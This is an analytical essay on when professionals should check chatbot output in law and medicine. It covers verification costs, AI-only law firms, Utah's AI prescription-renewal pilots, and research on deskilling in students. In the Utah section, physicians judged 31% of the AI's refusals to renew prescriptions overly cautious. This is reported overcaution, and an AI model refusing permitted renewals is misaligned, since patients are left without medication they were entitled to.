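The price of treating a bleed is a poor measure of the harm to the patient, who may die. Adding up gains and losses also ignores who receives them. The doctor or hospital saves time, while the harm falls on one patient, who may not know that anyone used a chatbot. A legal client who loses money can at least sue and perhaps recover it. However, doctors' time matters to patients too, since 33 hours is enough for about 100 appointments of 20 minutes. If checking prevented only one bleed in 50,000 questions, the time spent on it would probably do more good elsewhere.

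In *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care medicine*, Devanand, Verghese and colleagues (2026) sort tasks into three tiers rather than assigning harm a numerical value. The tiers depend on how badly an error could hurt a patient, whether doctors could reverse the decision, and how much clinical judgment it takes to use the output safely. Discharge summaries are in the lowest tier. Guideline summaries are in the middle tier, where the clinician should treat the output like advice from a junior colleague. Drug dosing, ventilator settings and end-of-life decisions are in the top tier, which the framework treats as unsuitable for routine use. The six authors set the tiers by consensus and present them as a starting point for research, since nobody has run trials of language models in intensive care.

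### Sorting tasks

Severity alone is not enough to sort tasks, because some dangerous errors are easy to catch and some minor ones are not. The table considers both:

| Task | What to check against | Effort of a good check | If an error gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording one's own text | The original | Low | Usually minor, except in contracts and orders |
| Summarizing a document at hand | The document | Low for what is in the summary, high for what is missing | Depends on who relies on it |
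| Finding authorities | The cases or papers themselves | Moderate | Minor in early research, serious in final advice |
| Drug dosing | A drug reference and the patient's chart | Low | Possibly fatal |
| Treatment plan | Guidelines, the patient and clinical judgment | High | Possibly fatal and hard to reverse |
| Court filing | Cases, statutes and the trial record | High | A lost case, sanctions |

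Devanand and colleagues put dosing and treatment plans in the same tier, but the two call for different precautions. A doctor can confirm a standard dose in a reference book in a minute, so the main danger is that she won't bother. For a simple dose, she could use the reference book instead of the chatbot. She can't look up whether a whole treatment plan suits her patient, so checking it properly means thinking the case through again.

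Rewording is usually the safest use, but Simon warns that an edit can read cleanly while narrowing a promise in a contract or removing an exception. He cites a University of Minnesota study in which AI revision improved the work of weaker performers but made the work of stronger ones worse. A lawyer who knows what her sentence was supposed to mean can quickly spot such changes if she compares the two versions.

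Summaries are harder to check because they can leave things out. Williams points out that the only way to find a missing case is to redo the search. For this reason, Simon wants someone with first-hand knowledge of the source material to review a summary. The same difficulty makes the low tier for discharge summaries look optimistic. Devanand and colleagues expect errors there to be easy to spot and reverse, though they still require a clinician's review. But if a summary leaves out a new prescription and the reviewer doesn't notice, the patient's family doctor may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

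Longer outputs also take more work to check. In *Generative AI in legal*, Runyon describes a framework for courts in which a clerk checks the references in AI-assisted research but only spot-checks routine data extraction. Spot checks work less well on long documents. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) considers drafts that have an even chance of containing no false claims, and otherwise contain two. To be 80% sure that a draft has no false claims, a reader who picks claims at random must check 5 in a 10-claim draft, or 40 in an 80-claim draft, and find no errors. A lawyer who knows which claims her argument rests on can check those first, though errors in the others could still embarrass her in court.

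### The verification-value paradox

Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, doubts that this sorting leaves lawyers much benefit. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), he argues that the more time AI saves in legal practice, the more pressing it becomes to check the output by hand, so its net value (the efficiency gain minus the cost of verification) is "often negligible". In the terms used above, *c* tends to rise with *s*.

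Yuvaraj starts from two flaws he considers structural. A language model has no grasp of whether its statements are true, and its users can't see how it reached them. Since lawyers can't trust that process, they have to check the output, and their duties of honesty require them to check it exhaustively. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he adds that the more we trust AI, the more its mistakes harm clients. He doesn't tell lawyers never to use it, but he thinks they underestimate how much work checking takes.

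Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of a chatbot that does research that would have taken a lawyer 10 hours and returns 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the point, which could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per case, which seems reasonable for careful reading. But a lawyer who did the research by hand would also have read those cases as part of her 10 hours. If checking takes eight hours, the chatbot still saves her two, though that is far from the transformation vendors advertise.

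*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine *Slaw*, rejects the paradox altogether. Lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and expert reports, and editing a decent draft is faster than writing one from scratch. People also misstate cases when they are tired or rushed. The article objects that Yuvaraj relies on dated studies of hallucination and has no data on how long checking takes.

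A lawyer with more than three decades in practice replied in a comment on the article that checking invented research is different from checking real research, because it can take a long time to establish that a case does not exist. This difference will matter less as search-based tools invent fewer cases. His other point, that lawyers must also check for what the chatbot left out, will stay relevant for longer.

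Slaw's complaint about the missing data is fair, and it applies to both sides. The article supports its own claim that editing saves time with a study of firms that use the tools. But settling the matter would take an experiment that timed lawyers on the same tasks with and without a chatbot, including all the checking, and graded the results.

Until then, the paradox is most convincing for work where checking means doing the task again, such as legal analysis whose conclusion could change if an authority is missing. It is much weaker where answers are slow to find but quick to confirm. A lawyer might need an hour to find the one clause in 300 pages that lets a supplier raise its prices, but only a minute to read it once a chatbot has given her the page number. Leigh Vickery of Level Legal takes a position close to this in Law Journal Newsletters (2026), writing that checking takes little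 effort for low-stakes tasks and a lot for core legal work. On this view, Yuvaraj has identified the tasks where chatbots help least, which is compatible with sorting tasks by risk.

Lawyers may also respond to the paradox by continuing to use the chatbot but no longer checking its work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will do this with automation in general, because the cost of producing work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. The lawyer with the memo has to check it every time, even though skipping the check would have caused her no trouble four times out of five.

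### Not knowing the error rate

The formulas require a value for *p*, which a professional reading a chatbot's answer rarely has. Published tests give averages for particular tools and sets of questions, and Williams argues that lawyers lack the task-specific error rates that would justify checking less. In *Using generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Scott, Reddy and colleagues (2025) warn doctors that good performance on one task does not carry over to seemingly related tasks, and that a system's behavior may change without notice.

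The ABA opinion allows less checking where a lawyer's experience with a tool gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it. National Law Review's *American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) calls this wrong, because last week's experience may not predict how an updated tool behaves today. Experience is weak evidence even if the tool never changes. In the memo example, the 90% check is worth doing unless *p* is below about 3.3%. To be 95% confident that it is, the lawyer would need to have fully checked about 90 similar answers in a row and found no material errors. Few lawyers have such a record for one type of question, and unchecked answers that caused no trouble don't count toward it.

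The chatbot's apparent confidence is not a safe substitute. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested models on Indian contract law and found high-confidence error rates of up to 31.7%. The models did well on established principles and badly on recent changes to statutes, so a lawyer can treat a recent change in the law as a reason to check more carefully. Other errors are harder to anticipate. In Dorf on Law's *AI Legal Research and Thoreau's Warning* (2026), a law professor describes how Claude gave him a wrong answer about state sovereign immunity. He knew the correct authority only because he had read the cases himself and checked whether later decisions had affected them, which is the work that an estimate of *p* was supposed to spare him.

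Supporters of proportionate checking can reply that the decision often doesn't require a precise *p*. If an error in a reworded email would cost $100 and a careful comparison costs $20, checking is worthwhile only when *p* is above about 22%, and most people can tell whether a tool makes errors that often when rewording. For a court filing, *L* is so large that even a very low *p* justifies the check. Devanand and colleagues' tiers are similar in that they depend on the consequences of an error, not on how advanced the system is. The difficult cases are those in between, such as a routine advice letter or a summary of a long medical record, where checking is slow and an error matters but is unlikely to be a disaster. Much professional work is of this kind, and a wrong guess about *p* there can lead a careful person to check too little.

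## The view that a good system should sometimes work without human review

The condition for a worthwhile check in the previous section, *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, assumes that a reviewer either catches an error or misses it. Real reviewers also change right answers to wrong ones. If *q* is the chance that a reviewer spoils a right answer, and *M* is the loss when she does, review is worth having only if

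$$p \times d \times L > c + (1 - p) \times q \times M$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that a system gets 2% of cases wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 10 errors and adds about 29, so the number of errors rises from 20 to about 39. Her review would reduce errors only if she changed fewer than about 1% of the right answers. If the system's error rate fell to 0.2%, that limit would fall to about 0.1%, because she would have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to get wrong.

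This is the main argument for letting some systems work alone, but its strength depends on how much harm the errors do. The same clumsy reviewer is worth having if each error she catches would have done ten times as much harm as each one she adds. For example, a doctor who orders an unnecessary blood test before renewing a prescription has made only a minor mistake.

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol make this argument for medicine. In a New York Times essay, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *The Future of Medicine* (2025), they questioned the assumption that a doctor with AI gets the best of both, citing research in which AI alone did better than doctors who used it. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that radiologists sometimes defer too much to the AI and sometimes discount its valid findings. In a July 2025 editorial, published and summarized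 by the radiologists' society RSNA (2025), he and Topol proposed a clear separation of roles. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* describes one version, which sorts scans by complexity and clarity so that the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

They want to divide the work between doctors and AI, and their editorial is about reading images. A program that looks for a few conditions on a chest X-ray has a much narrower job than a chatbot that will answer anything. In law, AI tools have outscored lawyers on research questions in some tests, but answering those questions is only part of handling a client's problem.

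### When the alternative is no help at all

The argument from access to professional help sets a much lower standard, because the system only has to do better than whatever the person would otherwise get. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds civil legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, argues that people should compare online legal services with what is available now, not with an ideal lawyer. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, has long argued that rules reserving legal work for lawyers make legal help unaffordable for ordinary people.

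The same argument applies to medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and another that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment. If a doctor must approve every renewal, someone may go without blood pressure pills while waiting to see one.

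However, a cheap and quick service will also attract people who already have a doctor or could pay a lawyer. For them, the service should still be compared with the professional. The Utah office says it doesn't know how the people who choose its pilot differ from other patients.

### Garfield AI

In spring 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, authorized Garfield.Law, the first firm there to offer its services purely through AI. Its founders, a commercial litigator and a quantum physicist, are aiming at people without lawyers and at small local firms, according to the Law Gazette. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025) reports that it works only for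 claimants, charges £2 a letter, and can draft claim forms, settlement letters and responses to documents.

The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considered a high-risk area for language models. This rules out the kind of error that got the lawyers in *Mata* and *Farris* into trouble. The system also needs the client's approval before each step. That is weaker protection than it sounds, because a shopkeeper chasing an unpaid invoice can confirm the amount but probably can't tell whether the claim is legally sound.

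Named solicitors remain accountable for Garfield's work, as Scottish Legal News' *England* explains. But at £2 a letter, 36 seconds of a solicitor's time at £200 an hour would use up the whole fee. If the firm keeps that price as it grows, its solicitors will be accountable for many letters they have not read closely. The access argument also applies only to Garfield's clients, though the people they sue may have no lawyer either.

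In February 2026 the SRA authorized a second such firm, LawFairy, which handles immigration questions. Thomas writes in *Future of law* (2026) that no other country's regulator has followed this approach.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has gone further in what it formally permits. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive some of its rules so that companies can test AI, and in October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the company's AI to renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written, for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start a drug or change a treatment, and the list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injectables. The agreement lasts 12 months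 and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a record of what pharmacies have dispensed, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. It then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

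The pilot started in January 2026. In October, a company called Nolla Health announced a second one, in which AI issues first prescriptions for creams and other topical acne treatments. Both plans reduce the doctors' role in stages:

| | Doctor approves each prescription first | Doctor reviews each one afterward | Doctor reviews a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
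| Nolla (acne) | First 100 patients | Up to 500 patients | 10% a month |

According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), Nolla needs 95% agreement from physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval to move to the next stage. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that Nolla's system chooses among preapproved treatments and does not cover severe acne.

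After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase, so it had only tested the AI with a doctor reviewing its recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes five months of results that the state published. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians considered 31% of the AI's decisions not to approve a renewal overly cautious.

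These figures give some support to the argument for autonomy, because the second physician apparently sided with the AI in about two-thirds of the disputed renewals. But second physicians reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so their reviews could only raise the AI's score. If they had also reviewed the approved renewals, they would probably have objected to some. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since begun an independent review.

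The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it went live, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The board argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026).

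The office gave a better answer in its May memorandum. Covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from the dispensing history alone. The office also conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards criticized particular drugs, the office proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring periodic physician visits for patients on certain blood thinners. So professionals can make a system safer by examining its drug list, even if nobody reviews individual prescriptions.

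### Who answers for an error

When a professional reviews the work, an injured client or patient knows whom to blame. The Doctronic agreement makes the company responsible for its system and preserves patients' legal remedies. The state also agreed not to discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor has no direct contact with the patient or another provider.

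In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May, Utah proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals under its pilot. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for patients' injuries.

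Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own requirements, which leaves open whether Nolla's app is a medical device that needs federal review. The Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene in the refill program, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but that is not a ruling that the program is legal.

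Supporters can reply that a legislature could solve these problems by making the company liable and requiring it to carry insurance. In 2018 the FDA authorized an eye-screening program to work without a specialist's reading, and the maker has accepted liability for the program's errors. Garfield's solicitors are already accountable under ordinary professional rules. Liability is a good reason to settle the terms before launch, but it doesn't show that a human must review every case.

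### Rare errors and ordinary patients

Rare, serious errors are harder to detect. About three months into the Doctronic pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents. If none occurs among the first 250 patients, the state can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.2% of patients suffer one. If one patient in 10,000 were gravely harmed, there would be an 88% chance of seeing no such case among the first 1,250 patients, the total for the two phases with full review. After that, reviewers would see only about one in ten of the harmful renewals, because they check a 10% sample. Doctronic must report any bad outcome it learns of, but a patient who bleeds may go to an emergency room where nobody connects the bleeding with the renewal.

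The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't show that the AI is safe. The College opposes autonomous renewals until there is independent, peer-reviewed evidence on whether the system misses significant problems.

Human doctors also make rare errors, and few of their renewals are audited. Doctronic has to log each decision, so once someone finds a mistake, the company can search for similar cases and correct the system for everyone. Until then, however, the system may repeat the mistake with every similar patient, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

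Good results on test cases may not carry over to practice either. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* explains that developers of imaging AI often leave out blurry scans and ambiguous diagnoses, which skews the results toward cases doctors already find easy. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and urgent care is a different task from renewing long-term drugs. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also criticizes how little evidence there was before launch.

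Testing in stages on real patients is a reasonable answer, as long as the system stays the same. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, and his co-founder hopes to add more drugs. These changes may be sensible, but the first-phase results would then come from an earlier version. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after it has been accepted, without the same scrutiny as before.

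### The moral crumple zone

Keeping a human reviewer doesn't guarantee that anyone exercises judgment. In a 2016 conference paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

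A doctor who has to approve a hundred AI renewals an hour, without access to the patients' lab results, would be in this position. So would a junior lawyer who signs advice in a field she doesn't know. The patient or client could sue them, but their signatures would do very little to prevent errors. Utah's promise not to discipline the named prescriber partly avoids this problem, although a patient could still sue. Garfield's solicitors have more control, provided they can change the system or shut it down.

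Elish's argument counts against token review. People can fix this either by removing the reviewer and making the company answer for the system, or by giving the reviewer the time, information and authority to do the job. The better choice depends on whether a properly equipped reviewer would catch enough errors to justify the cost.

### Which findings would justify autonomy

For a given task, the case for autonomy would be convincing if studies found all of the following:

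1. On ordinary cases, the system alone leads to less total harm than the same system with a qualified reviewer who has adequate time and information. For people who would otherwise get no help, it has to do better than no help, and the study has to show that such people are the ones using it.
2. Grave errors are rarer than an agreed limit. If the limit were one in 10,000, researchers would need to follow about 30,000 cases and find none.
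3. The results still hold after each important change to the system and for each new group of users.

Agreement rates can't establish the first finding, because when a doctor and the AI disagree, either may be wrong. The most direct test would randomly assign cases to be released with or without review, have experts judge the results without knowing which cases were reviewed, and track what happened to the patients or clients. Utah's phases run one after another, so a difference between them could come from new patients or new software. Random assignment during the second phase would avoid this problem, and would be best suited to low-risk drugs such as allergy pills. The same evidence would be far harder to get for legal advice, because outcomes may take years to appear and may depend on much besides the advice.

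## The view that students should learn the work before relying on a chatbot

The calculation of when a check is worth doing treats *d*, the chance that the check catches an error, as a given. Many teachers of law and medicine point out that *d* depends on what the checker knows, and that people learn to judge this kind of work mainly by doing it. A lawyer who has written 40 memos on filing deadlines will probably notice when a draft leaves out whether the client is suing a city, but she may miss the gap if a chatbot wrote those memos for her. In the earlier memo example, a weaker check was enough to turn the chatbot's gain into a loss, and a lawyer who never learned the work can't tell how good her checks are.

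Teachers who hold this view mostly accept that professionals will use chatbots, but they object to students relying on chatbots before learning the skills they will need to check the output. *UC Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) quotes a defender of the school's new restrictions, who argues that a lawyer without basic skills in case analysis and argument won't recognize a good argument from a language model. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, uses AI for almost everything himself but bans it for his first-year students.

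The physician Rachael Bedard writes in *AI made me a better doctor* (The Straits Times, 2026) that she is confident she has mastered what doctors do, but less confident that she can keep up with the facts. AI therefore helps her where she needs it. Her students and residents have not yet gained that mastery.

### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin (2025), in *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use*, distinguish "deskilling", losing a skill, from "never-skilling", failing to develop an essential one. They add "mis-skilling", in which a chatbot's errors teach or reinforce the wrong thing.

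Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, consider never-skilling the greater danger. In a Guardian article, summarized in Chinese by IT之家's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), they argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn the skill, but one who never learned it may not. A trainee asked for possible diagnoses used to struggle, offer an incomplete list and learn from what she had left out, sometimes with embarrassment. Now she can get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence, including conditions that had never occurred to her. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who has a chatbot list the causes of sudden breathlessness and so may never build the mental model that separates heart problems from lung problems.

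Researchers can detect a loss of skill by testing experienced people before and after they start using AI. To detect a failure to gain skill, they have to compare beginners who train with AI to beginners who train without it. Ke and colleagues developed the idea of never-skilling for medical education in a 2026 Nature Medicine article, but Monnerat cautions in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* that direct causal evidence in clinical trainees is still lacking.

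People can still be novices in some areas after they graduate. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that an experienced clinician may know little or nothing about a particular condition. Many of the OpenEvidence questions described earlier came from clinicians asking about someone else's field, where they are in much the same position as a student.

### What schools require

Berkeley Law's AI policy, which took effect in summer 2026, is apparently the strictest of any leading US law school. It bars students from using AI to conceptualize, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work they submit for credit, and from using it at all in exams. For research papers, they may use it only to identify sources, according to LexBlog's *What Berkeley Law’s AI policy prohibits, and what it allows*. Instructors can set different rules in writing. California Courts Newsroom's *UC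 Berkeley Law School bans most AI use following plagiarism issues* (2026) reports an exception for courses that teach students how to use AI in practice.

UC Berkeley Law explains in its *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that future lawyers may need to use AI fluently, but they also need the cognitive skills to assess its work. A more immediate reason for the policy, according to Hansen in *AI Use Is About to Be Banned at UC Berkeley Law*, was that professors kept finding misrepresented or nonexistent cases in students' work. Dean Erwin Chemerinsky, quoted in UCLA Faculty Association's *AI Ban at Berkeley Law* (2026), said "we want to be grading the students' work".

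If the aim is to protect skill, searching for cases is an odd choice for the one chatbot use that Berkeley permits, because a student who never learns to search for cases herself can't find the ones the chatbot missed.

Other law schools have made different choices. The University of Chicago prohibits using AI in exams or in ways that resemble plagiarism, but allows grammar correction and other limited help, according to Daily Journal's *Berkeley Law School Adopts Sweeping Restrictions on Student AI Use*. The University of Texas changed its policy in June to prevent a loss of skills (Bloomberg Law's *University of Texas Law Alters AI Policy to Stop Skills Loss* (2026)). By contrast, Case Western Reserve's law school began requiring first-year students to earn a certificate in legal AI in 2025.

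Medical schools have focused more on how students use the tools. The University of Missouri's medical school set up a committee to bring AI into the curriculum without losing critical thinking. Under its approach, a teacher might ask students to identify which parts of a model's answer are accurate and which are made up (AAMC's *Could using AI erode a doctor’s ability to think?*). According to an editorial described in BMJ Group's *Overreliance on AI risks eroding new and future doctors’ critical thinking*, students and doctors already use these tools widely, but few institutions have policies on them.

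The ABA, which accredits US law schools, requires them to teach legal analysis, research and writing. The Liaison Committee on Medical Education, which accredits US MD programs, requires them to develop students' critical judgment. These requirements are older than chatbots, and a school could cite them to support either banning chatbots or allowing supervised use.

### The case for letting students use chatbots

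Critics of bans point out that graduates will work with these tools, as most of the 2022 law graduates in the survey described earlier already do. They argue that students who never use a chatbot under a teacher's supervision will make their first mistakes with it while working for clients.

Bans are also hard to enforce. TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) found that nearly everyone who commented on the policy expected it to be difficult or impossible to enforce. Daniel Linna of Northwestern's law school told the Daily Journal that the rule would be "unfairly enforced", which may be worse than no enforcement. Honest students who do the work without AI compete for grades with classmates who use it, and a teacher may suspect someone who merely writes like a chatbot. Bans can also lead students to hide their use of AI. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of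 AI*, a presentation for medical teachers, warns that residents use AI badly and in private when their teachers never show them how to use it.

Linna agrees that students will learn poorly if they use AI while teaching stays the same, but he wants to change the teaching. Northwestern is exploring AI simulations in which students practice oral arguments, negotiations and answering questions in class. A chatbot can also explain material when professors are unavailable. In a Stanford study reported in ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds*, law professors preferred AI answers to students' questions over other professors' answers. That is good evidence about the quality of the explanations, but it doesn't measure what students learn from them.

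Some critics question whether the old skills will still matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalls worrying about young surgeons who trained on keyhole and robotic surgery and didn't know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they no longer need to, because surgeons can handle many of those complications without open surgery. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, has lost the skill of reading a map and doesn't mind.

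But a skill is safe to lose only when nobody needs it to catch the technology's mistakes. Pupils could do less long division once they had calculators, because a calculator's answer rarely needs checking. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) also questions the comparison with calculators, because AI now performs higher-level work, such as judgment and interpretation, that calculators left to people. Chehade's surgeons also had a long transition, during which patients with complications still needed someone who could operate the old way. If chatbots became reliable enough to work without review, students would have less reason to learn to check them, but someone would still have to establish that reliability.

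### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology. The study looked at image-reading software rather than a chatbot. The software marks possible growths on the live video during a colonoscopy.

Researchers looked back at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the software at four Polish centers, in the three months before the centers introduced it and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 226 of 795 procedures before and 145 of 648 after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop of 6 percentage points could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5.

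If the software caused the drop, the harm is serious, because a missed adenoma may become cancer. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so different patients or seasonal changes could explain some or all of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether the doctors would have recovered. And scanning a moving image for something small is quite different from working out what an appellate decision means. The study is a reason to look for similar losses among chatbot users, but not to assume that they would be the same size.

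It also doesn't cover beginners. A somewhat more relevant Danish study, described by the AAMC, found that experienced endoscopists detected over 12% more tumors with AI help, while inexperienced ones did not improve significantly. The software was apparently most useful to people who already knew what to look for.

### Students' performance with a chatbot

Most experiments on law and medical students measure the students' work while they have access to a chatbot. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a patient case. They then consulted a chatbot built for the exercise and ranked the diagnoses again. The second ranking was more accurate than the first for 65 students, less accurate for 26, and equally accurate for 94.

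The students who started out weakest gained the most, though they also had the most room to improve. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did those who stayed the same. So students could tell that the chatbot had changed their minds, but apparently not whether the change was for the better. The lecture did not prevent the 26 bad changes, and without a comparison group that skipped it, there is no way to know whether it prevented others.

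Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, randomly assigned 164 law students to take an exam without a chatbot, with optional access to one, or with optional access and about ten minutes of training. Compared with untrained access, training raised use from 26% to 41% and grades by 0.27 points, roughly a third of a letter grade. Students with untrained access did no better than those without a chatbot. This supports the critics of bans, since it suggests that students don't learn to use a chatbot well simply by having one.

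Results have also improved with newer models. *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023) found that GPT-4 helped law students with simple multiple-choice questions but not with complex essays. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. A later trial tested a reasoning model and a retrieval tool with 127 students at Minnesota and Michigan (Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*). Schwarcz says these tools helped everyone, including the strongest students.

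A student could do better in every one of these experiments without learning anything, because the improvement might come from the chatbot. To find out what she has learned, researchers have to test her without the chatbot.

### Performance after the chatbot is taken away

*AI Cosmos* (October 2026), the newest randomized trial of legal learning, compared a conventional chatbot with a system that puts the learner into a structured scenario with AI agents in roles such as mentor. Both used the same language model. Learners made greater gains in legal reasoning with the structured system, which was developed by the Tsinghua University team that ran the trial. The comparison shows that the form of the help matters, but it does not show whether either form beats studying without AI.

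Schwarcz and three Minnesota colleagues, Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland and Allan Erbsen, came closer to testing the teachers' fear. In fall 2025 they gave about 100 second- and third-year law students an unfamiliar problem about restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* sets out the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Who used AI |
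|---|---|---|
| Write a memo stating the legal rule from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the rule to new facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Everyone |

Students who used the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the first memo wrote first memos that were 50% to 70% better, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, and showed no loss of comprehension on the questions. They then wrote better second memos without AI. The researchers had predicted that these students would do worse once they no longer had the AI.

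In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz said that AI had given these students a better understanding of the rule, which carried over to the second memo. His evidence is that their advantage on that memo disappears once the researchers account for the quality of the first.

The pattern could also have arisen because the students had their first memos in front of them while they wrote the second. Those who had used Gemini were working from better notes, which Gemini had helped to write, and better notes would produce the same pattern even if these students understood no more than the others. The questions the students answered from memory are a better test of understanding. Their answers showed no harm, but six questions could easily be too few to detect a modest difference.

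The trial also provides little evidence about beginners. Every participant had completed a year of law school, and the researchers told the AI group to read the sources, check Gemini's answer and ask follow-up questions, so these students still did much of the work. The experiment took three hours, which is too short to measure long-term loss of skill. Schwarcz himself considers that loss the biggest risk and says there are no data on it, so he still keeps AI out of his first-year classes.

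There is less randomized evidence on medical students. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 trial in which students using an AI-driven learning platform scored 84.47, against 81.72 for the others. The students using the platform also spent 41.5% more time studying each day, which could account for the whole difference in scores.

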